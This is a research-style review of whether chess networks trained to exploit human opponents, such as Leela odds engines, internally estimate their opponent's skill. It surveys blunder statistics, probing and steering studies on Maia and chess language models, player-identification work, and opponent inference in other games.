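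Real blunder rates are higher and depend heavily on the position. Jordi_Agost, in *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves*, counted moves that lose about a pawn's worth of advantage in games with three minutes per player. In undecided positions, players rated 1200 to 1299 made such mistakes on 14.7 percent of moves, and players rated 2800 to 2899 on 4.4 percent. When the player was ahead, the rates were 24.5 and 12.7 percent. By the same calculation as above, a move by the lower-rated player gives 0.080 nats in undecided positions and 0.051 nats when that player is ahead. The lower figure is the better guide because people start well ahead against an odds engine. At that rate, four moves would give only about 0.2 nats, even with a 1,600-point gap between the two candidates.

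Time pressure makes it harder to infer a player's skill from their moves. Players rated 2000 to 2099 blundered on 12 percent of moves with more than a minute left and on 22.7 percent in the last ten seconds. A Leela network doesn't receive the clock times, so it could easily mistake a strong player in time trouble for a weak one. The difficulty of the position matters too. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) measures it partly by counting the legal moves and how many of them are blunders. A mistake is weaker evidence of a player's skill when most of the available moves were mistakes. To use mistakes as evidence, the network has to evaluate the opponent's recent moves as well as the current position.

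Moves that aren't blunders, such as the choice of opening, also provide evidence about the opponent. So does the current position, because it results from every move so far. If the engine started a knight down and the material is level by move 20, the opponent has probably made a mistake, even if it happened too long ago to appear in the history. The 58 percent figure is therefore too low to be an upper limit on what the network could infer.

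Clock times help a network estimate players' ratings from their games. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) trained a network on complete Lichess games. Its estimates were wrong by 182 points on average, compared with 346 for always guessing the mean rating. Without clock times, the error rose to 239 points.

An odds network would probably do worse, even with the whole game as input, because only one side's moves come from the person. In games between people online, opponents usually have similar ratings, so both players' moves help to reveal either player's rating. In the 117 million games Kumar used to train Otter, about two-thirds of the pairs were in the same rating band and 97 percent were in the same or neighbouring bands.

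In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) used a program to sort games into seven skill groups. With the first 16 half-moves, it was right 31.7 percent of the time, against 14 percent for random guessing. With 100 half-moves, its accuracy fell to 26.8 percent. More evidence can't make the best possible guess worse, so the drop must come from the method, which predicts each move from at most the four before it and doesn't keep track of the board.

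### When knowing the opponent pays

Suppose half of all opponents find the reply to the trap with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.9. The trap scores 0.42 against the first kind and 0.18 against the second, which averages 0.30. The safe move also scores 0.30, so an engine that can't tell the opponents apart averages 0.30 whatever it does. An engine that knows which kind it faces sets the trap only against the first and averages

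$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.42) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30) = 0.36.$$

Knowing the opponent is therefore worth 0.06 points each time the choice comes up. That knowledge would be worth nothing if every training opponent had the same $q$, because the same move would be best against all of them.

A network that has to infer the opponent's type gets only part of this gain. Suppose the players who miss the reply more often also blunder on 6 percent of moves, and the others on 1.5 percent. The engine's best policy is to set the trap if it has seen a blunder and play safe otherwise.

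| Opponent's moves seen | Best guess is right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.300 |
| 4 | 58% | 0.310 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.329 |
| Opponent's type given | 100% | 0.360 |

After observing four of the opponent's moves, the engine gets about a sixth of the possible gain. This is a favourable case, because the engine's two options start out equally good and even slight evidence makes one better. In the earlier version of the example, where the weaker half find the reply with probability 0.5, perfect knowledge is also worth 0.06. But the trap is then the better choice on average, unless the probability of facing a weaker player falls below 37.5 percent. Four clean moves lower that probability only to 45 percent, so the engine should set the trap whatever the four moves were, and it gains nothing from observing them.

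Distinguishing opponents also helps odds networks during fine-tuning, which trains them to predict results and moves. Once the trap is on the board, the expected score is 0.42 against one kind of opponent and 0.18 against the other. A value head that separates them makes smaller errors than one that always predicts 0.30, even if the engine's best move never changes. Telling opponents apart can also improve the policy head's predictions of the human side's replies.

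But with only four moves of history, these improvements would be small. In the blunder example, the network should give a 3.75 percent chance of a blunder on the next move before it has any evidence. Four clean moves lower this to 3.5 percent, and one blunder among the four raises it to 5 percent. The network's limited capacity may be more useful for other things.

### An early network with opponent features

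He He and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from information about their opponents in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They gave their agents a separate module for observations of the opponent, because the opponents varied and called for different counter-strategies. In one version, several sub-networks each estimate the value of every action, and the opponent module sets the weight of each estimate. They compared this version with a standard agent that treats opponents as part of the environment.

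One of their tests used quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players can buzz in before the question ends. The opponents came from records of real players, and the module received each opponent's number of questions answered, average buzzing point and error rate. The standard agent averaged 0.95 points per question, and the agent with the module averaged 1.29. The standard agent had adapted to the most common kind of player, who buzzes between a quarter and halfway through the question. Against players who waited until the last quarter, the standard agent lost an average of 1.01 points per question, while the agent with the module gained 0.56.

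The other test was a simple soccer game on a grid, against a program that chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. The agent with the module averaged about 0.68 per game and the standard agent about 0.65. The module probably helped mainly by making the game easier to learn, since telling the two versions of the opponent apart could add little to the score. In the same paper, an agent trained only against the attacking version scored 0.897 against it and 0.480 against the defensive one, an average of 0.69. Switching to an agent trained against the defensive version whenever the opponent defended would have raised that average only to 0.70.

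Performance gains from opponent features are therefore weak evidence that an agent distinguishes its opponents. Comparing the best single strategy with the best strategy for each opponent is more informative, and this also works for an odds engine. A researcher could fine-tune a separate network against each human-imitating opponent, then test every network against every opponent. If one network does nearly as well against each opponent as the network tuned for that opponent, training offers little reward for adapting moves to the opponent.

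### What a probe should find

An odds network that trains only against Maia 1900, which imitates human players, gains nothing from identifying its opponent, because the opponent never changes. A person who has just blundered may be tired or weaker than their rating, but Maia's move probabilities depend only on its input and fixed weights. The network should therefore learn a built-in assumption about its opponent instead of estimating the opponent's skill and habits in each game.

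A probe might still predict human players' ratings better than chance, because the input contains some evidence of rating and the parent network already processes recent moves and material for other reasons. The probe should do about as well on the parent network as on the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning should instead make the network's evaluations more optimistic for the engine, whoever the opponent is.

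**Several opponents without labels.** When a network trains against several unlabeled opponents, telling them apart is useful if they differ enough to affect its predictions or its best moves. A probe should then distinguish them better in the odds network than in the parent, as far as the input allows. Replacing the earlier positions with another plausible history, while keeping the current position, should change the probe's output.

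*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training against varied opponents can produce this kind of inference. Its agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent trained against randomly chosen simple strategies, without being told which it faced, learned to find the best response within a single game. The agent received the whole game so far as input, which makes the task much easier than for a Leela network.

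*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) also provides some evidence about the form such an estimate might take. The researchers trained networks with memory on tasks such as predicting a coin whose bias changed from one episode to the next. The ideal learner needs to remember only the counts of heads and tails, which are the task's sufficient statistics, a summary that keeps everything relevant. The networks behaved almost exactly like ideal learners, and the researchers could translate between the networks' internal states and those of the ideal learners. In the blunder example, the corresponding statistics are the numbers of blunders and clean moves. The logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of these two counts, so a linear probe could read it if the network represents the counts. But the internal states of untrained networks often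 matched about as well, probably because even random connections preserve traces of recent inputs.

When a network takes the player's rating as an input, as Maia-2 and Maia-3 do, a probe can read the rating simply because it was supplied, and the network has much less need to infer skill from the moves. If a researcher supplies a rating of 1200 with moves typical of a 2000-rated player, the probe's estimate should mostly match the supplied rating, unless the moves contain information that the rating lacks.

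A supplied rating can strongly affect a network's output. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest skill setting and the best move at higher settings, with the board and weights unchanged. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) gave a Leela network an added branch that takes a written description of the player, including the rating. The original weights stayed frozen, yet the predicted moves varied continuously with the rating in the prompt. The network can therefore respond to skill when an added component supplies the rating, even though its own training gave it no reason to estimate skill.

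Weis and colleagues also tried the other two regimes. When they trained agents against a single other learner, or told them whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting against each other. They take this as a sign that the agents no longer learned to infer their opponents from play. The defection fits the predictions above, but in these runs they measured cooperation and didn't look for an opponent estimate inside the networks.

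The Leela odds networks have no rating input, so they belong to one of the first two regimes. Kaufman says only that the training games use a human-like "net or nets", so each network may have faced one opponent or several. He also mentions a single network trained for both knight and rook odds. If the volunteers used weaker opponents for the rook-odds games, the missing piece alone would have indicated the opponent's strength, and a probe that detected only which piece was missing could appear to detect strength.

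## What have probes found about player skill in chess networks?

Researchers have found information about players' skill inside several chess networks, but all of these networks were trained to imitate players rather than beat them. To predict a move, a network needs to represent the skill of the player who is about to move, whereas a network trained to exploit a person would need to represent its opponent's skill.

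### Skill inferred from the moves

A network can learn something about players' skill without receiving their ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two language models on the text of 16 million Lichess games. Each model received a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The text contained no ratings, board descriptions or rules, yet the larger, 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

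Karvonen then recorded the models' activations between turns 25 and 35, when the moves should have revealed something about the players, and trained linear probes to predict White's rating. The probes were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for probes of an untrained network with random weights. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, and in such a narrow range even a poor method comes close. Omori and Tadepalli's rating-estimation network had a larger error, 182 points, but its players varied much more in rating. When training Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues avoided this imbalance by resampling the games so that all skill levels appeared equally often.

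To get a sharper contrast, Karvonen trained probes to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5 percent of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6 percent on an eight-layer model, compared with 69.3 and 70.2 percent on untrained networks of the same sizes. Training therefore added about 20 percentage points. An untrained network has learned nothing about chess, so the probes' accuracy on it must come from traces of the text that survive the random layers, such as the choice of opening.

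The probes for skill did best at the final layer, while probes for the positions of the pieces did best at layer 12 of 16 in the larger model. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the board and the plausible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that the skill estimate affects the choice of move in the last layers. But probes of the untrained networks also improved with depth, which Karvonen could not explain, so part of the improvement towards the final layer may not come from what the network learned.

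The probes predicted White's rating, but they may not have detected White's skill specifically. The network predicts both sides' moves, and online opponents usually have similar ratings, so a probe that detected Black's skill or the general quality of play would have done almost as well. Games between unequal players would distinguish these possibilities, but Karvonen didn't analyse such games separately.

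Even so, this is the closest that published work on chess has come to finding a network that estimates its opponent's skill. The network's only input was the moves, so whatever the probe read must have depended on how the game had gone. But the network used this information to continue the game as its players would have, and its training did not reward it for exploiting their weaknesses.

### The skill vector

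Karvonen also tested whether the network uses the information, by steering it, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by highly rated players and over 2,000 games by low-rated players, and took the difference as a skill vector:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the original activations at a layer, $h'$ is the altered ones, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive $\alpha$ should make the network play like a stronger player and a negative one like a weaker player. He applied the vector throughout each of the network's games against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the network's average score over 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win.

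| Network and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the skill vector helped only a little in games that began from the normal starting position. Karvonen argues that the network had little unused ability, because the average player in its training games was rated 1690, already above the network's own level.

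Random moves lowered the larger network's score from 69.6 to 16.7 percent, and the vector restored about half of the loss. Karvonen thinks the network treats a game with 20 random moves as a game between weak players, so it predicts more weak moves. In support of this, his probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. However, the probe may partly detect strange positions, which are more common in weak players' games.

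The increases in score are better evidence than the decreases, because almost any disturbance can make a network play worse, while one that makes it play much better is harder to find by accident. Karvonen also checked that the altered networks still made legal moves more than 98 percent of the time. Adding vectors taken directly from the probe's weights raised scores too, which shows that the direction the probe reads affects the network's moves. After random moves, these vectors raised the larger network's score to 42.2 percent, almost as much as the averaged activations did, but the smaller network's only to 24.7 percent.

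The vector changed how well the network itself played. Karvonen didn't test whether the network would choose different moves against a weaker opponent, such as setting a trap it would otherwise avoid.

### What a supplied rating changes

Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the players' ratings as inputs, so researchers have studied how those ratings affect the rest of the network instead of probing for them.

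*Playing Dumb* tested whether Maia-2 has less chess knowledge available when it imitates a beginner, or has the same knowledge and uses it less. The study defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the current position, such as a knight fork, a pinned bishop, or a piece on a particular square with more attackers than defenders. It used linear probes, trained for each concept and each of Maia-2's 11 rating bands, to detect whether the concept was present. Half the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

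The probes were about 96 percent accurate whatever rating the network received. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across rating bands. Probes trained on activations from the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate on activations from the lowest, which suggests that the network represents the concepts in much the same way at every rating.

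The researchers then tried to make Maia-2 play better moves at its beginner settings. They used positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. In one experiment, they retrained only the policy head's final layer, which turns the activations into move probabilities. In another, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They amplified the features most closely associated with the concept relevant to the position and, for comparison, did the same with random features. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move.

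| Rating supplied | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

To check whether the retrained layer had only learned to correct for the beginner settings, the researchers retrained it on activations from the highest rating alone. It still chose the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band, so the beginner's activations must already have contained most of the information the layer needed.

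However, the researchers retrained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. The experiments also covered only concepts visible in the current position, leaving out plans that take several moves. A new final layer can recover the best move, but the original network may adapt to ratings outside its final layer, since Maia-2 receives the ratings at each attention layer.

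The main lesson for an odds engine is that a network can represent a good reply while predicting that a person will miss it. If a probe finds the one good reply to a trap in an odds network's activations, that doesn't mean the network predicts the opponent will play it. Researchers have to get the network's estimate of $q$, the probability that the opponent finds the reply, from somewhere else, such as the policy head's output on the opponent's turn.

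*Playing Dumb* does not isolate the effect of the opponent's rating, because the researchers always set both players' ratings equal. Any effect they measured could have come from either rating or from both together.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied where in Maia-3 the rating has its effect. He removed the contribution of each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed the network's preference for a given move. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most for forks lay deeper in the eight-layer network, by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer on average. The same shift occurred for blunders, which become less likely as the rating rises, so growing confidence in good moves can't explain it. Litman varied a single skill setting and didn't separate the opponent's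 rating from the player's. The result is a reason to probe every layer, because a layer that matters at one rating may matter less at another.

### Recognising individual players

A rating measures a player's strength but not which mistakes the player tends to make. Research on individual players comes closer to what an exploiter would want to know.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 players. On average, each copy predicted its player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best standard Maia network. Fine-tuning needed many games per player, since accuracy rose from 53.2 to 55.0 percent with 5,000 games but fell from 52.7 to 49.7 percent with only 1,000.

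The copies can also identify players. The researchers ran all 400 copies on some games by an unknown player and picked the copy that predicted the most moves correctly. The table shows how often this gave the right player. A random guess would be right 0.25 percent of the time.

| Games available | All moves | After the first 10 half-moves | After the first 30 half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
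| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Players' mistakes were at least as distinctive as their other moves. Using only the blunders from 100 games, the researchers identified the player 98.9 percent of the time. A simpler classifier that looked only at how much each move worsened the player's position was right at most 1.4 percent of the time. Players are therefore distinguished mostly by which mistakes they make, which an average error rate doesn't show. Knowing these mistakes is useful to an exploiter, because a trap works only against someone who makes that particular kind of mistake. But the blunders may have included familiar errors in the player's usual openings, which are easier to recognise than errors in new positions.

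McIlroy-Young and colleagues also worked out how many moves are enough to identify a player. Suppose that each copy predicts a move correctly with probability $p$ for other players and $p(1+\varepsilon)$ for its own. With $n$ candidates, the right copy will make the most correct predictions with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of moves exceeds

$$\frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

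If the copies are right 50 percent of the time on other players and 55 percent on their own, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. For 400 candidates and 90 percent confidence, the formula gives just under 20,000 moves. This estimate is cautious, since 100 games, or roughly 4,000 moves by the player, were enough in practice. The more alike the players are, the smaller $\varepsilon$ is, and halving it quadruples the number of moves needed.

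These networks model the person they imitate. The researchers wanted chess programs that could teach people by anticipating their mistakes. They contrast this aim with opponent modelling in games such as poker, where a program predicts an opponent's actions to exploit them. Predictions of a chess player's mistakes could also help a program exploit that player, but none of these networks learned to use them that way.

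In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to recognise players without predicting their moves. It turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and games by the same player get similar lists. Given 100 games by an unknown player, the network picked the right person out of 2,844 candidates 98 percent of the time. Much of this came from the openings, because a simple comparison of the players' first five moves was right 93 percent of the time. When the researchers ignored everything before move 15, the network was still right 86 percent of the time.

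Strength alone can't explain this. Among players rated close to 1900, the network was right 92.6 percent of the time, although having fewer candidates also makes the task easier. It identified only 31 percent of elite players, whom it had not seen in training.

Part of what the network detects may still be a preference for certain kinds of position. Even without the opening moves as input, it grouped elite players by their favourite first move. When the researchers split a player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two groups were on average as far apart as the games of different players. Odds games start with a piece missing, so players may not be able to use their usual openings, and a style probe trained on ordinary games could lose much of its evidence.

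### Separating style from rating

Newer systems describe each player with a short list of numbers inside a shared network. This takes much less data than training a separate copy of the network for each player, and it lets researchers compare players' lists directly. The lists can also represent more kinds of difference than a rating can. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' bot Allie places every player on a line between a weak endpoint and a strong one, so it can't represent differences in style between equally strong players.

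Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. Their system, Maia4All, replaces the embedding for a rating band with one for the individual player. For a new player, it starts with a mixture of embeddings from well-documented players whose moves look similar, then adjusts the mixture to fit the new player's games. With about 20 games, it raised the accuracy of move predictions from 51.4 to 53.2 percent. Its player-matching component also picked the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89 percent of the time.

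When plotted in two dimensions, the embeddings of new players form a band that runs from weaker to stronger players. Tang and colleagues take the spread around this band as a sign of individual style. The plot doesn't show how much of an embedding reflects strength and how much reflects style. Tang and colleagues gave both players the same skill level, as *Playing Dumb* did, so the embeddings describe only the player being imitated.

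Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, learned a style vector, which describes how a person plays, for each of 47,864 chess players. Given 100 games by one of these players, they could identify that player's vector 94.4 percent of the time. They could also blend several players' vectors, or shift one player's vector towards those of players who share a chosen trait, and have the network play in the resulting style. Both methods change whom the network imitates without giving it the goal of beating that person.

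*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) measures how far such vectors separate style from strength. The system, MATILDA, leaves Maia-3 unchanged and adjusts its move probabilities using an engine's evaluations and a 32-number vector for each player. Maia-3 already receives the player's rating, so encoding strength in the vector should add little. Carlson checked this by training a linear probe to predict each player's average rating from their vector.

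The linear probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that it accounts for, was 0.12 for players rated 1000 to 2500 and 0.16 for players above 2500. When Carlson shuffled the ratings among the players, it was about −0.01, as expected by chance. The vectors therefore contain some information about strength, but not much that a linear probe can read. Carlson attributes the higher figure for strong players to Maia-3, whose response to ratings is unreliable above 2600. The vector may have to supply what the rating input fails to convey.

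The separation between style and strength depended on how Carlson initialized the vectors. $R^2$ rose to 0.48 when he started new players' vectors from the average for players of similar rating. An odds network has neither a rating input nor separate style vectors, so nothing in its design would separate style from strength. A probe for either one would probably pick up the other as well.

The vectors also helped only a little. After Carlson excluded engine accounts, they improved MATILDA's predictions by 0.41 percent for players rated above 2500 and by 1.10 percent for weaker players, judged by the probability it gave to the moves actually played. For the stronger group, its most likely move matched the player's move hardly any more often. The vectors helped most in the opening and made predictions slightly worse when players had less than ten seconds left.

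A new player's vector began to improve predictions after about 60 of their moves. With ten moves, it made predictions 0.79 percent worse, or 0.83 percent better if Carlson started it from the average for the player's rating. Information about strength therefore helped almost at once, while information about style took about two games to help. A network trained specifically to infer style might need fewer moves than Carlson's method, which fits each vector from scratch. But with only a few moves to go on, estimating strength will probably be more useful than estimating style for any network.

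### What carries over to odds engines

Karvonen's result makes it reasonable to look for an estimate of the opponent's skill in an odds network, and it suggests looking first at positions where the human is to move. In those positions, the odds network has to predict the next move of an opponent of unknown strength, which is almost the same task that Karvonen's models had.

A Leela network would have much less evidence, though. It receives only the position and the opponent's last four moves, whereas Karvonen's models received every move of a game that had lasted at least 25 turns. Four moves are also far fewer than the studies of individual style needed, so a failed probe for style would be stronger evidence that the input was too limited than that the network couldn't learn style.

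None of these studies shows that a network trained to win represents its human opponent, or that skill information available on the human's turn is also available when the engine chooses its own move. No one appears to have published a probe of an odds engine.

Steering an odds network would also need a different interpretation. When Karvonen subtracted the skill vector, his network played worse, as expected if it was imitating a weaker player. If steering lowered an odds network's estimate of its opponent's skill, the network should set more traps but play no worse in other positions. But the same weights predict both sides' moves, so a low-skill vector taken from the human's turn might make the engine play like a weak human. To distinguish the two effects, a researcher would have to check which moves changed and whether the new moves work better against a weaker opponent.

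## Do networks trained to beat opponents in other games encode them?

Researchers have also probed networks that play with or against others rather than predict what people will do. They have recovered other players' goals, hidden cards and habits from these networks' activations. The closest result to an estimate of skill comes from a cooperative game, where an agent's memory contained information about how fast its partner worked. None of the agents played against people.

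### Partners' goals and abilities

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment of this kind. Three agents moving on a plane share a reward for covering three landmarks without colliding, so each must judge where the others are heading. Each agent's network receives that agent's velocity and the current positions of all the agents and landmarks, but no record of earlier moves. After training, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up covering.

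Probes of the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. They did worse on the second hidden layer and on the raw input, and about the same as guessing on the network's output. Everything in a hidden layer comes from the input, so the first layer must have put the information in a form that a linear probe can read more easily. However, random weights can sometimes do that too, and Matiisen and colleagues did not test an untrained network. The probes also beat guessing at the first time step, before the agents had seen their partners move, so some of what the probes read was the layout of the landmarks.

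With the standard training method, the probes were even more accurate, but this was because each agent had developed a favourite landmark. One agent went to the same landmark in 99 percent of successful episodes, so a probe could predict that agent's goal by always giving the same answer. Shuffling the agents' order in every episode removed these preferences.

The preferences also made the agents inflexible. Matiisen and colleagues replaced two of the three agents with simple programs that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. In one training run, the remaining agent and its two scripted partners covered all three landmarks in 65 to 78 percent of episodes when the free landmark was the agent's favourite, and in 2 or 3 percent when it was the least favourite. The agents had a built-in assumption about where their partners would go, which looked like an ability to read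 intentions when the partners were familiar. Probes of an odds network should therefore be tested with opponents that the network did not meet in training.

Unlike a goal, which lasts for one episode, skill is a trait of the player. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for something closer to skill. Their agent worked with a partner in a simulated kitchen with two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Partners differed in how quickly they could do each task. The agent could tell its partner which task to do, so it could serve more soup if it worked out what the partner was good at. It was rewarded only for soup, and its network had a memory that lasted through the episode.

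At the start of an episode, linear probes of the agent's memory predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random data. Their accuracy then rose as the agent saw more of its partner, which is how an estimate of an opponent should behave.

The researchers also trained two comparison networks. One always had the same partner, and the other met many partners but could not direct them. The probes' accuracy rose during the episode for both, though it was highest for the network that met varied partners and could direct them. A network's memory can evidently retain traces of a partner's speed even when the network has little use for them. The evidence that training encouraged the network to form an estimate of its partner is therefore the difference in accuracy between the networks, since accuracy would have risen during the episode anyway.

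### Hidden cards

Researchers have probed networks that play competitive games more often for the opponent's cards than for the opponent's ability. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play Indian rummy, in which two players each try to arrange 13 cards into runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either an unseen card from the deck or the top card of a face-up discard pile, then discards a card. The network first imitated games by a strong search program, then learned by reinforcement learning against two weak rule-based programs. It then won 53.9 percent of its games against the search program.

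Mohan recorded the network's activations in 6,000 games and trained a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The probe was trained on 80 percent of the games and tested on the rest. Splitting the data by game matters because the opponent's hand changes by at most one card per turn. If positions from one game had appeared in both sets, the probe could have matched a test position to its game and repeated the hand from the training set.

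The comparison was a card-counting rule that rules out every card in the player's own hand or the discards and treats the remaining cards as equally likely. Mohan used two main measures:

- **AUC** is the probability that a card the opponent holds gets a higher score than a card the opponent doesn't hold, when both are picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.744 and card counting 0.710.
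- **Top-13 recall** is the share of the opponent's 13 cards that appear among the 13 highest-scoring cards. The probe reached 47.2 percent and card counting 37.3 percent, or about 6.1 cards against 4.8.

The gap in AUC is small because ruling out visible cards is enough for a good score. The probe does clearly better on recall, which depends more on ranking the remaining cards.

Mohan concludes that the network has learned to infer the hand from what the opponent draws and discards. The card-counting baseline is too weak to establish this. As Mohan describes it, card counting gives no extra weight to a card that the opponent has openly taken from the discard pile and kept, although anyone watching knows where that card is. The network's input marks these cards separately, so a linear model using only the raw input could probably beat card counting. Mohan does not report how well such a model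 does.

Even a convincing result would concern the hand, which changes every game, rather than the player's skill and habits, which carry over. The probe's data came from games against three programs of different strength, so Mohan could have used the same activations to test whether the network distinguishes its opponents, but did not report such a test. The two programs used in reinforcement learning played almost identically, so telling them apart would have done little to improve the network's play.

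In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained a network to play Skyjo, a card game with face-down cards, and to predict the winner and the players' final ranking. At its best, it won 75.3 percent of its games against a standard version trained without the extra predictions. Haile suggests that these predictions make the network more likely to keep information about hidden cards and opponents, but a higher win rate alone doesn't show that it does.

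### The raw-history baseline

Language models are useful for testing the probing method because researchers can give them a complete record of play and ask them what they have inferred. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three openly available language models in repeated games in which both players choose between two actions. The opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from earlier rounds. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the model's activations just before it chose its own action, and also asked the model for them directly.

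The probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons, including the one for the opponent's hidden card in a simplified poker game. A model's stated answers about an opponent can therefore be a poor guide to the information inside its network.

Sobotka and colleagues then ran a comparison that the rummy study lacks. They trained a linear model directly on every earlier action and payoff, the table of possible payoffs, and the round number. This model predicted the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probe of Llama 3.1 70B did. The best estimate of how often an opponent chooses an action is roughly how often the opponent has chosen it so far, which a linear model can work out from the list of moves. A successful probe for this property is therefore weak evidence that the network has formed its own estimate.

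The baseline did no better than chance on two other targets, the game's Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type. For the second, the prompt described two possible strategies, and the model had to work out which one the opponent was using. That requires comparing the history with both descriptions, which a linear model of the raw record can't do. The probe stayed well above chance on both targets, so the network must have computed some of the information the probe used.

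An odds network needs a different version of this baseline. Whether a chess move was a blunder depends on the position in complicated ways, so a linear model of the raw board would be too easy to beat. A better baseline would predict the opponent's rating from the size of each recent mistake, as measured by a strong engine. If it did this as well as the probe, the network might represent only how good the recent moves were, and the probe might be computing the rating from that.

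Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probe's estimates changed by the right amount after each move. For an ideal learner, that amount is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which was $\ln 4$ after a blunder in the earlier example. The probe's changes followed the ideal ones fairly well at first, but by the tenth round the correlation had fallen below half its initial value. For Llama, the changes also became too small, as if later moves counted for less than they should. This test is more demanding than measuring accuracy, and it would suit any chess network whose input contains enough of the game.

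### From estimate to action

Sobotka and colleagues next steered the models by adding the probe's weights to their activations, to make them act as if the opponent had a different strategy. They compared the result with how each model played when the opponent really had that strategy. In the repeated games, steering moved the model's choices closer to how it played against the real strategy in about 70 percent of trials, where chance would give 50 percent. In poker, steering one of the models, gpt-oss 20B, to act as if the opponent held a stronger card did no better than chance.

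Weak steering might mean that the models make little use of the estimate, or that the probe found only part of what they use. In about 95 percent of the repeated games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play, which is separate evidence that the models fail to use information they have. One cause was a preference for whichever action was labeled "A".

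None of these language models was trained specifically to win the games they played. An odds network is trained on the results of its own game, which more strongly favors using what it infers to choose its moves. The size of the gap in language models is therefore a poor guide to the gap in chess networks. The gap does show that a probe can recover an accurate estimate from a network that plays badly.

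A model can also play well when its opponent's type is hard to decode. In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type. Llama did so 94 percent of the time in the version of the task where the type was hardest to decode, and less often in the versions where it was easier. The researchers suggest that Llama may have chosen its actions in that version directly from the history and the payoffs, without working out the type.

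Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, asked whether good play is evidence of an accurate model of the opponent. They had language models play a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two places, in which the seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. Most opponents were programs that keep an explicit estimate of what the other player will do next, so the researchers could compare a language model's predictions with the opponent's true probabilities and beliefs. They tested what the models said and did, but did not probe their activations.

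Fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good choices raised its average score per 50-round match against one of these programs from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A version also fine-tuned to write out its reasoning improved in both roles too. But when Xie and colleagues tested that version's predictions of the opponent's next move on six recorded matches, the mean squared error was 0.131, higher than the 0.052 it would have got by always predicting 50 percent.

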